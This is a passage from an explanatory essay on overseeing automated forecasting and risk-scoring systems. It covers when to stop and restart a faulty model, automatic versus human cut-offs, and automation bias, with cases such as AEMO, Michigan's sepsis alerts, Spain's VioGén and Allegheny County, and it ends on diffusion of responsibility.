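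The remedy is to attach a production time to every forecast and have the receiving software reject any that is too old. RUCOOL, an ocean research centre at Rutgers University, applies an age limit to its radar data. *Outage Information* (2025) shows an automatic notice on 27 October that files were more than eight hours old and that an operator should investigate. The notice cleared 17 days later, on 13 November. An age limit reveals that a feed has stopped, but users still need a fallback that can last until somebody repairs the feed.

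A recently produced forecast can still rest on old data. A sensor can stick at one value while its readings still carry a "good" quality mark, and AEMO warns that this fault can make a farm generate too much or too little. Software can look for readings that never change, but the test has to suit the source. Six identical readings of 61.3 megawatts in a row from a wind farm probably mean a stuck sensor, but a solar farm normally reports zero all night.

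### When to stop

An operator rarely knows for certain that a model is faulty. Let *p* be the chance that it is. If the operator keeps the model running, the expected loss is

*p* × loss when faulty + (1 − *p*) × loss when sound.

If the operator stops it, the loss is the fallback loss plus the cost of switching. Stopping is the better choice when that total is smaller, which means when

*p* > (fallback loss + switching cost − loss when sound) ÷ (loss when faulty − loss when sound).

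Suppose that over the next hour the fallback would lose $6,000 and switching to it would cost $1,000. The model would lose $2,000 if it is sound and $30,000 if it is faulty. The threshold for stopping it is then a fault probability of (6 + 1 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2) = 5 ÷ 28, or about 18 percent. An operator who thinks the model is probably sound should still stop it if there is a one-in-five chance that it is faulty, because a faulty model would lose so much more than the fallback.

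The threshold depends heavily on the quality of the fallback. A fallback loss of $3,000 lowers it to 7 percent, and a loss of $12,000 raises it to 39 percent. At $29,000 or more, stopping never pays, even when the model is certainly faulty. The threshold also depends on how long the fault would otherwise last, because the organisation pays the switching cost only once. For a five-hour fault with the same hourly losses, the threshold falls from 18 percent to 15 percent.

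The formula is correct only if the fallback performs equally well whether or not the model is faulty, which it will not if both use the same broken meter. Suppose the fallback loses $20,000 when the meter is bad and $6,000 when it is sound, and a bad meter is the only fault the operator suspects. The threshold then doubles to about 36 percent. A fallback that uses separate data is therefore worth having even if it is slightly less accurate on ordinary days.

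### Human and automatic cut-offs

Few operators will calculate *p* in the middle of the night, but an organisation can work out in advance which warning signs push it past the threshold. Software can then stop the component automatically, or an alarm can alert a person, who decides whether to stop it. An automatic cut-off responds within seconds at any hour, but it catches only the faults its designers thought of. A person can notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a forecast that omits a storm visible through the window, but needs time to investigate.

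AEMO uses both methods for the forecasts that wind and solar farms submit. Under AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023), software compares each farm's forecasts with AEMO's own every week, looking at the previous one, four and eight weeks. A forecast stays in use if its mean absolute error and its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, are both no higher than AEMO's over at least one of those periods. Otherwise AEMO withdraws it until it passes a later test. Control room staff can also withdraw a forecast immediately, without contacting the farm first, if a gross error threatens the market or the grid.

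Such an automatic test also depends on the standard it uses. AEMO upgraded its own forecasting systems in late 2022, which changed the comparison for every farm. WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance* notes that AEMO resumed withdrawals on 28 February 2023, after a three-month grace period.

The weekly test could not have caught the false zeros of August 2025 in time because the incident was over in half an hour. A simpler check might have caught them by holding back new figures whenever the combined forecast for a group of farms dropped by more than 1,000 megawatts in one five-minute run while their meters showed steady output. The software would then use measured output until a person had reviewed the forecast. The limit would have to allow for real events, such as a storm that forces many wind turbines to stop.

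Any such limit will produce false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of a model's runs are faulty, and an alarm catches 90 percent of those but also goes off in 5 percent of sound runs. A market with 288 runs a day would then have about 14 false alarms a day. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real fault is about 15 percent, slightly below the 18 percent threshold. If a second alarm with the same accuracy but independent errors also sounds, the chance rises to about 77 percent. A sensible rule would be for the operator to investigate when one alarm sounds and for the software to stop the component when both do.

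Too many false alarms can force an organisation to change its alarm thresholds quickly. AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in Automated Procedures Expedited Consultation* concerns automated checks on the services that keep the grid's frequency steady. The checks wrongly flagged so many market intervals for review that companies complained about the number of automatic notices. AEMO consulted them urgently on new thresholds, partly because planned line outages were about to trigger many more notices.

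Separate limits for a warning and a stop can reduce the problem if they are far enough apart. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for supervising medical AI, includes a test on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that can damage organs. The system rejects a version that catches less than 65 percent of sepsis cases, and sends one that catches at least 65 but less than 66 percent to clinicians for review. If 300 of the 4,067 patients in the test had sepsis, the gap between the two limits would be only three patients, which leaves almost no room for human judgement.

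### How Michigan paused its sepsis alerts

A shutdown can cover only part of what a component does. In August 2025, only one provider's forecasts had to stop, and other farms could keep using theirs. An organisation can also withdraw a forecast for one region, or keep it on the screen but stop it from triggering anything. The University of Michigan's hospital did something like the latter in April 2020, when it paused alerts from a sepsis prediction model.

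The model came from Epic Systems, which supplies software to many US hospitals. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and Michigan set the alert threshold at 6. Most alerts were false even before the pandemic. In nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, the model sent an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

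Karandeep Singh, one of the hospital's researchers, told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that when COVID-19 arrived, nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that felt "untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Singh headed its Clinical Intelligence Committee, but neither Piatek's article nor the study that Singh and colleagues published the following year identifies who ordered the pause.

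*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the nurses' reports matched the alert counts. The researchers collected scores from Michigan and three other health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| Daily figures across 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
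|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but its cause is less clear, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home. If none of the 3,525 patients who disappeared from the count would have set off an alert, the other 6,634 would have produced all 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14 percent. Losing healthy patients could therefore explain a rise from 9 to 14 percent at most, and something else must account for the remaining 410 alerts a day. The new patients may have been sicker, so that more alerts were justified, or dataset shift may have made the model less accurate.

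Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Some later accounts express more certainty. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* states that the model could not adapt to changing patient demographics, so the hospital had to deactivate it. This explanation may be correct, but the alert counts don't establish it.

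The pause could have been sensible even if the model was as accurate as before. Each alert takes a nurse's time, and a true alert does little good if nobody is free to respond. The researchers also note that hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. But the researchers didn't track patients' outcomes after the pause, so the study can't show whether staff missed cases the model would have flagged.

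Michigan apparently stopped only the alerts, since the study's scores run until 25 April. If the component keeps producing scores, staff can later compare them with patients' diagnoses and decide whether to use the model again, which they can't do if they switch off the whole component.

### Who may stop it, and for how long

In the Michigan case, the people who saw the trouble worked inside the organisation. Residents affected by a city's automated systems usually have no way to stop them. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving people outside the control room some power to do so. Despite its name, the proposal is mainly about shutdown. It lets people pause an automated controller and replace it with a fallback that engineers have already tested.

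| Authority | Grounds for stopping | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Designated city official | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality pass agreed limits | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident may ask for a stop, but only the official or the board can order the two longer kinds. The engineer may act before the evidence is complete, provided someone logs and reviews the decision. This division is sensible because an engineer facing immediate danger can't wait for a committee, and a month-long stop needs more thought than one person can give it on shift.

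The safe fallback depends on the system. If a power shortage forces cuts, the controller rotates them among neighbourhoods, limits how unequal the cuts can be, and spares clinics and lifts. A public building stays between 20°C and 24°C while people are inside. Traffic lights change to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle and buses priority on chosen routes.

Mushkani tested these fallbacks in simulations. In the power shortage, 76.5 megawatt-hours of demand went unmet with or without the fallback, but the amount lost by people with medical or accessibility needs fell from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours. Relative to their demand, they lost 5.61 times as much power as everyone else without the fallback and 0.69 times as much with it. In the building, the fallback spared older visitors two uncomfortably cold hours and used about 1 percent more energy. At the traffic lights,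 the median pedestrian wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by 6 seconds.

The data were synthetic and the simulations simplified, as the paper acknowledges. The results follow partly from the design. The original power controller weighed costs in a way that disadvantaged the protected group, and the fallback had a built-in limit on inequality, so an improvement was almost certain. Everyone else's unmet demand rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours, an increase some residents might reasonably object to. The simulations also provide little evidence of how well an engineer, an official or a civic board would use these powers, because they modelled the controllers and not the people deciding whether to stop them.

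### Restarting

A time limit keeps a temporary stop from becoming permanent, but the model is no safer when the limit expires if nobody has found the fault. Someone should therefore decide at that point whether to restart the component or extend the stop. The person on duty should be able to stop a component without anyone else's approval, but a restart should require the model owner to agree that the fault is gone and the operator to agree that the timing is suitable.

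The arithmetic also supports more caution about restarting, because the organisation is now on the fallback and leaving it would incur the switching loss. With the same illustrative losses, restarting is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is below (6 − 1 − 2) ÷ 28, or about 11 percent. The operator should stop the model when the chance is above 18 percent, restart it when the chance is below 11 percent, and otherwise leave things as they are. The gap between the two thresholds also prevents a component from switching on and off every few minutes as the evidence fluctuates.

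An average error can be a poor guide to whether a component is ready to return. Suppose a wind farm's forecast normally has a root mean squared error of 5 megawatts, and AEMO's has one of 5.5. One day, six of the farm's forecasts are wrongly zero while it is producing 80 megawatts. Measured over one week, the farm's forecast error rises to 6.6, but over eight weeks it rises only to 5.2. AEMO requires a forecast to pass the test over only one of its periods, so this one could return at the next weekly test even if nobody had repaired the software.

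After the August 2025 incident, AEMO moved the affected farms to its own forecasts and kept the provider's out of use until it was satisfied that they no longer posed an increased risk, WattClarity reports. The provider changed how it releases software. Before any restart, engineers should be able to explain the fault and show that the repaired component handles the data that caused it. They can then run the component alongside the fallback without using its output, and return it to service in one region before the others.

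### Drills and manual skill

Operators can't know that a fallback works until they have used it. In a drill, they stop the component on a quiet day, start the fallback and check that every system downstream has received the new figures. They should record how long the change takes and how large the fallback's errors are, because the stopping threshold depends on both. Some drills should take place at night or at a weekend. AEMO's outage in March 2025 lasted from late afternoon until the next morning, so a fallback that relied on a day-shift forecaster would have been of little help.

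Staff can replay the data from a past heatwave, with the model's output hidden, and make the decisions again. This tests the conditions in which a forecast matters most, which quiet days don't. Mushkani also proposes that community representatives take part, so that the people who may later order a stop have practised doing it.

Manual forecasting is the fallback most likely to weaken from disuse. A forecaster who used to predict demand every morning may, after five years of approving a model's figures, no longer remember how much a cloudy holiday lowers it. New staff may never have learned. If this doubles the fallback loss in the earlier illustration from $6,000 to $12,000, the stopping threshold rises from 18 percent to 39 percent, so the organisation has to keep using a much more doubtful model because it has no good replacement.

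Regular practice takes little time. On one shift a week, the forecaster could write down a forecast before seeing the model's, because someone who has already seen the model's figure will tend to stay close to it. The next day, the forecaster could compare both with actual demand. After a few months, the records would show how accurate manual forecasts are and which forecasters need more practice. If none of them can beat the simple rule of using yesterday's demand as the forecast, that rule should take over first in a shutdown while they improve.

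## Why do operators leave wrong forecasts standing?

Even an operator who can forecast well by hand may accept a wrong figure from the model. Some errors are hard to see, and an operator who does suspect one may not have time to check it or may fear being blamed for a mistaken override.

### A shift in numbers

Suppose an operator reviews 400 forecasts in an eight-hour shift, and 2 percent of them are wrong enough to need changing. The operator catches half of the wrong ones but also changes 5 percent of the good ones.

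| | Operator changes it | Operator leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Good forecasts | about 20 | about 372 | 392 |
| All forecasts | about 24 | about 376 | 400 |

Only 4 of the 24 overrides fix a wrong forecast. The operator judges 95 percent of the good forecasts correctly, but there are 49 good forecasts for every wrong one, so even a 5 percent error rate on the good ones leads to more mistaken overrides than correct ones.

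A record like this reduces confidence in overrides. The operator learns the next day that most of the changes were unnecessary, and a manager who reads the log may tell staff to leave the model alone. Suppose the operator then steps in only when very sure, changing 1 percent of the good forecasts and catching a quarter of the wrong ones. The operator now makes about 6 overrides, of which 2 are right. The success rate has doubled to a third, but 6 wrong forecasts go out instead of 4.

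The original 24 overrides may still have been worth making. If fixing a wrong forecast saves $5,000 and needlessly changing a good one costs $500, the overrides saved the organisation about $10,000 overall. They would break even if a fix saved about five times what a needless change cost.

Checking also takes the operator 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds per forecast, which is more than 40 percent of the shift, or 50 minutes for each error caught. At two minutes per forecast, it would take over 13 hours. A manager who fills the shift with other duties has in effect decided that most forecasts will go out unchecked.

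### Trust built on good forecasts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the research and describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A grid operator who starts plants to meet a forecast spike while the meters show steady demand makes a commission error.

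Accepting the model's forecast is a reasonable shortcut most of the time, because checking takes effort and the model is usually right. But the forecast also influences what people look for. Green cites experiments in which people unknowingly gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised.

Experience gives operators limited protection against accepting wrong automated outputs. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. According to Green, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

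Long stretches without errors make people less watchful, so a better model can be harder to supervise. If one forecast in 500 is wrong, 45 percent of 400-forecast shifts contain no errors, and an operator can check carefully for days and find nothing. That record is good evidence that the model usually works, but it doesn't help the operator much in judging a forecast made after a weather feed fails.

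### Little time and nothing to compare

Time pressure strengthens automation bias. The EDPS cites work by Cummings (2017) on aviation, where people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's answer, especially when they have to decide quickly.

More time helps only if the operator has something to check the forecast against. Without recent meter readings or a second forecast, an operator can reject 3,000 megawatts as absurd but can't tell whether 30,000 should have been 32,000. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, she pointed out, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

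An explanation from the model doesn't give operators an independent check on the forecast, because it comes from the same data and calculation. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The evidence is mixed, since other research cited by the EDPS found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly on difficult tasks. Giving operators a separate source of data seems safer than relying on explanations.

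Lost skill has a similar effect to missing information. An operator who is out of practice at manual forecasting has little sense of which figures are implausible. It then becomes sensible to defer to the model, which leaves the operator with even less practice.

### Blame for the wrong override

Operators can blame the model when they accept a wrong forecast, but overriding a correct one is visibly their own mistake. This unequal blame can make it safer for them to leave a suspect forecast alone, even when doing so is worse for the organisation.

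Suppose a wrong forecast left standing costs the organisation $9,000, and a needless override costs $1,000. If *p* is the chance that the forecast is wrong, the organisation gains from an override when *p* × 9,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1,000, or when *p* is above 10 percent. If the operator expects 2 units of blame for following a wrong forecast and 6 for overriding a right one, the operator is better off overriding only when *p* is above 75 percent. When *p* is between 10 and 75 percent, the organisation would gain from an override, but the operator has good reason to leave the forecast standing.

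Managers can add to this pressure, as some did in Poland's job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, so it is unclear from this case how much of their reluctance came from fear.

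### Spain's police risk scores

VioGén is a Spanish police system, in use since 2007, that forecasts whether a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a form about the case, and software converts the answers into a risk level that helps determine her police protection. Spain had 111,166 active and supervised cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*).

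Officers could change the risk level VioGén assigned but kept it in 95 percent of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, attributes this figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave journalists about the same figure in 2024, which may be a new count or the old one repeated. Eticas concluded that officers were delegating the decision to the system and that it was unclear who was responsible for the result. It also cited research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload rises.

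A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that supervision has failed. In the shift example, a perfect supervisor would accept 98 percent of the forecasts, the imperfect operator accepts 94 percent, and someone who changed one in 20 at random would accept 95 percent. To judge the officers' supervision, we would need to know whether they changed the right 5 percent. This is hard to measure even with good records, because when an officer raises a woman's risk level, she also gets more protection, which may prevent the violence the officer expected.

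According to interior ministry figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, about 8 percent of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those rated at "low" risk reported further harm. Current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score.

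The score may still have been useful. About 85 percent of active cases in November 2024 were in the groups rated as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If that share is typical, the rate of killings was roughly four times as high among the women with higher scores, since the groups rated as low risk made up 85 percent of cases but 56 percent of the reviewed killings. But most of the victims were in the groups that received the least protection, where an officer who looked beyond the score could have made the most difference. Officials replied that the software had helped police with limited resources to protect women and reduce repeat attacks.

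Officers can also make a score less accurate. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes the case of a woman in Spain who had asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "not appreciated" without further inquiry. In September 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the interior ministry because the Civil Guard had not protected her adequately.

The current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025 and let officers raise the automatic level but not lower it. Officers may raise it only when signs that the form does not capture make this necessary to protect the woman. At later assessments, they may also consider information from other institutions. Each of the four levels (low, medium, high and extreme) carries mandatory protection measures, so raising the level creates work for colleagues,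 which could discourage some increases.

The rules give officers more to check the score against. Officers must try to compare the woman's account with other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment. They must also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to point out an error. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35 percent of women in the sample knew their score. Eticas acknowledges in the AI Incident Database that the sample was not representative.

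The form is about to change again. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported in December that the ministry was preparing a new assessment after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will have to introduce it. New indicators include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Better indicators should reduce the number of errors officers need to catch, but they won't make officers more likely to notice those that remain.

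### Staff who corrected a faulty score

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at spotting wrong scores. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong inputs, often zeros, into the live calculation.

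De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Of the families investigated in this range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

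Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. A high enough predicted risk of removal gave a case a "mandatory" label, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with that label and 57 percent of those that had it only because of the fault, which shows only some ability to recognize the error. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers found no comparably strong correction of overestimates.

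The researchers suggest several reasons for the good results. Staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct history. They had time to read those records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study can't separate these influences or show whether people hired later would do as well.

Most of the errors were small, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction. Staff also corrected individual cases without identifying the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but warn that they might instead have trusted those inputs and stopped consulting the original records. An override log could help, because a model owner who saw staff repeatedly rejecting low scores for families with long histories would have reason to check the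 data.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Allegheny's staff had information, time and skill that many organisations assume their operators have. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight lists 12 such assumptions, of which two concern the technology, seven concern how people and machines interact, and three concern how people behave.

| Mistaken assumption | Why it can fail | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | The real world is more varied | A Tesla on autopilot missed a white truck against a bright sky |
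| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not detect its own limits | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't affect human judgement | Its output frames the choice | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong suggestions |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The person may simply accept the output | Police in Durham often followed reoffending ratings |
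| Operators have the authority to decide | They may lack power or fear the consequences | Advisers to a UK exams regulator couldn't alter its grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Each can add to the other's weaknesses | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override flight software |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Screens, rules and workloads get in the way | Polish job advisers rarely had a practical way to intervene |
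| Explanations improve oversight | They can create false confidence | Clinicians followed wrong advice that came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | People miss subtle errors | Doctors lacked the time to challenge IBM's cancer-treatment advice |
| Operators know what to do | They may have no clear instructions | Basque judges and police had too little training to interpret a violence score |
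| Operators are able to do it | They may not be ready to take over | An Uber test driver was watching television before a fatal crash |
| Operators have suitable intentions | Targets can pull them another way | Australian welfare staff issued debt notices under pressure for volume |

Several of these cases involve vehicles or treatment advice instead of forecasts, and they do not show how common such failures are. The evidence on the last assumption is broader. The EDPS summarises experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests first. An operator with enough time and information can still leave a wrong forecast standing because the error suits the employer.

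### Can oversight make a bad tool look safe?

Green goes further and concludes from the same kind of evidence that policies on human oversight of government algorithms don't work reliably. He examined 41 documents on such oversight, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone approve each output. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion or require "meaningful" oversight, but Green argues that people are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones, even with explanations and training.

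Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. The promise of a human check reassures lawmakers and the public, so an agency can adopt a tool they would otherwise reject. If the tool causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using any algorithm that people don't trust without frequent overrides.

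One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion and required warnings to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only to support sentences they would have chosen anyway. To improve sentences, it has to influence them, which brings back the concerns about its errors.

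The Allegheny study is the best evidence against the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green mentions it but gives more weight to contrary findings. Its results suggest that lawmakers could require particular working conditions instead of a vague human presence. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whom the EDPS follows, name four such conditions: a means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the role. They treat oversight as one of several ways to reduce risk, which is an easier standard to meet than reliable protection.

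Much of Green's evidence also concerns how people judge ordinary predictions, where overrides often do harm. Operators may be more valuable in rare, large failures, such as the forecast spike that affected prices in Texas in October 2025, which control room staff noticed. A study of average accuracy would barely show that benefit.

Green wants algorithms to be supervised, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs the tool and give evidence that its form of oversight works, then obtain public approval before using it. Laux (2023), also summarised by the EDPS, likewise distrusts the overseers. He would rotate them, involve several people in their decisions and let those affected go to court. These are good proposals, but approval before use can't catch a fault that appears only in live data, as Allegheny's did. Agencies need both institutional checks and a capable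 person on duty, and they should have to measure how many errors that person catches.

### Remedies and their evidence

Planted errors provide that measurement. Airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. A control room could similarly show the operator a forecast that is 2,000 megawatts too low while the market software keeps using the real one. Once the operator responds, or a short time limit passes, the screen would reveal the test so that nobody dismisses a real fault as a drill.

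Planting eight errors in the earlier shift would double the number of wrong forecasts to 16. With the same skill, the operator would catch 8 and still change about 20 good ones, so the share of overrides that are right would rise from one in six to more than one in four. Measuring an operator's skill takes many tests, though. For someone who catches half the errors, the standard error of the measured catch rate is 10 percentage points after 25 tests and 5 after 100.

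The EDPS recommends this method but gives no figures for how much it helps. Results from airports may not apply to forecasting, because a weapon is visible in an X-ray image, while a wrong forecast can look just like a right one. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience system failures during training have less automation bias, but Green notes that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Experiencing failures may therefore reduce the bias more than warnings do, but organisations should keep testing whether the effect lasts.

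Having operators **record their own estimate before seeing the model's** can reduce automation bias, and it keeps them practised at manual forecasting. The EDPS reports this reduction for AI-assisted radiology, again without giving an effect size. The recorded estimates also let a reviewer see how often an operator abandoned a good estimate for a worse one from the model. Operators could not record estimates for 400 forecasts in a shift, but 20 chosen at random would take 40 minutes at two minutes each.

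**Protected time** works best when operators spend it on the forecasts most likely to be wrong. The 3 hours and 20 minutes in the example is enough for 30 seconds on each of the 400 forecasts or five minutes on each of 40. If software picked out 40 suspicious forecasts that included 6 of the 8 errors, an operator might catch 5, compared with 4 before. But operators may then assume that the other forecasts are fine, so a few of the 40 should be chosen at random. The evidence that extra time helps is indirect, because Allegheny's staff had time to read the records but the researchers didn't test what would have happened with less.

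Protecting operators who make reasonable overrides addresses the unequal blame for overriding and accepting forecasts. A manager can promise not to punish an operator who had a sound reason for an override, even if the model turns out to have been right. The promise will be more believable if reviewers examine a sample of accepted forecasts as well as the overrides, and judge both by whether the choice was sensible given what the operator knew at the time. The EDPS considers freedom from fear a condition of real oversight, though its evidence comes from cases such as Poland's rather than from a trial.

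Protected operators should still face scrutiny. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they were socially accountable for their decisions. An operator who expects to explain accepting a forecast, as well as overriding one, has a reason to check it first.

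## How does automation spread responsibility until nobody holds it?

Suppose a forecasting component causes harm and an investigator interviews everyone involved. The operator says the figure he accepted looked normal, and the model owner says the current version passed its test. The provider says it met the terms of its contract, and the manager says he staffed the shift according to a plan that a committee had approved. All of them may be telling the truth, and the investigator may still be unable to say who should be held responsible for the harm.

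### Three failures that share a name

People often use "responsibility gap" for any of three different failures. In the earlier example, the demand forecast is 2,000 megawatts too low on a hot evening, and a warehouse loses its food in the shortage.

There is a true **responsibility gap** if it would be unfair to blame anyone. For example, a model might respond to an unusual mix of heat and humidity in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, even though everyone had worked carefully.

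In **diffusion of responsibility**, several people do something wrong, but each contributes so little that none of them feels responsible for the shortage. For example, an engineer skips a test, a manager understaffs the desk, and an operator glances at the forecast for five seconds.

A **moral crumple zone** is a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term, compared this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. In the example, the company dismisses the operator because the log records that they accepted the forecast, even though they had 20 seconds to decide and nothing to compare the forecast with.

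A company can end the diffusion of responsibility on paper by making the operator responsible for every forecast. But an operator who lacks the time or power to change a forecast then becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could not prevent.

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) uses a stricter definition of a gap, taken from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible, such as a computer program, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, and a normal person would have been responsible for doing the same thing. The last condition excludes bad luck. If a careful human forecaster would also have missed the hot evening through no fault of their own, the shortage was an accident and not a responsibility gap.

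The word "fully" in this definition helps explain why people confuse gaps with diffusion. If five people each bear a little responsibility for the low forecast, nobody is fully responsible, so the case could count as a gap even though all five are partly at fault.

### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether that person has a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected habitually blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had no real part in the decision, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which excuses every member.

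In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to computing, where responsibility is hard to assign because designers, engineers and programmers all work on one system. She added three further barriers to accountability: people see bugs as inevitable, so nobody answers for them; people blame the computer itself; and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does. The stakes were clear from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or injured patients.

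A forecasting chain involves even more people than a single program, because data suppliers, weather services and the people who set thresholds all affect the final number. Thompson's method still works here, but an investigator can't test anyone's excuse without a record of who chose a threshold and what they knew.

Sharing a task among more people can also make each of them less careful. The best-known case is the bystander effect, in which nobody in a group feels responsible enough to act. Bleher and Braun (2022) discuss it in *Diffused responsibility* in connection with AI systems that advise doctors.

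Suppose one forecaster, working alone, catches half of all serious errors. The company adds five reviewers, and all six now assume that someone else will check carefully, so each catches only 10 percent. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, slightly less than the forecaster caught alone. If each had still caught half, together they would have caught about 98 percent.

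### A machine that nobody can predict

Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) is based on a lack of control and foresight, so it would apply even if only one person ran the machine. The manufacturer or operator of a machine is traditionally responsible for what it does, but Matthias argued that this is fair only if they can predict its behaviour. A machine that learns can behave in ways that they are in principle unable to predict, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

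This argument is most persuasive for forecasting models that keep learning. If a model updates its weights every night, the model owner has never tested the version running on Thursday. The owner can't review Thursday's forecast in advance and decide whether to take responsibility for it.

But the argument sets too high a standard for foresight. A model owner may know from past records that the forecast is 2,000 megawatts too low on about one evening in 100, without knowing which evenings. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 percent. The owner and the manager can therefore foresee the harm and prepare for it with spare capacity or a second forecast. It is fair to hold them responsible for preparing, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error.

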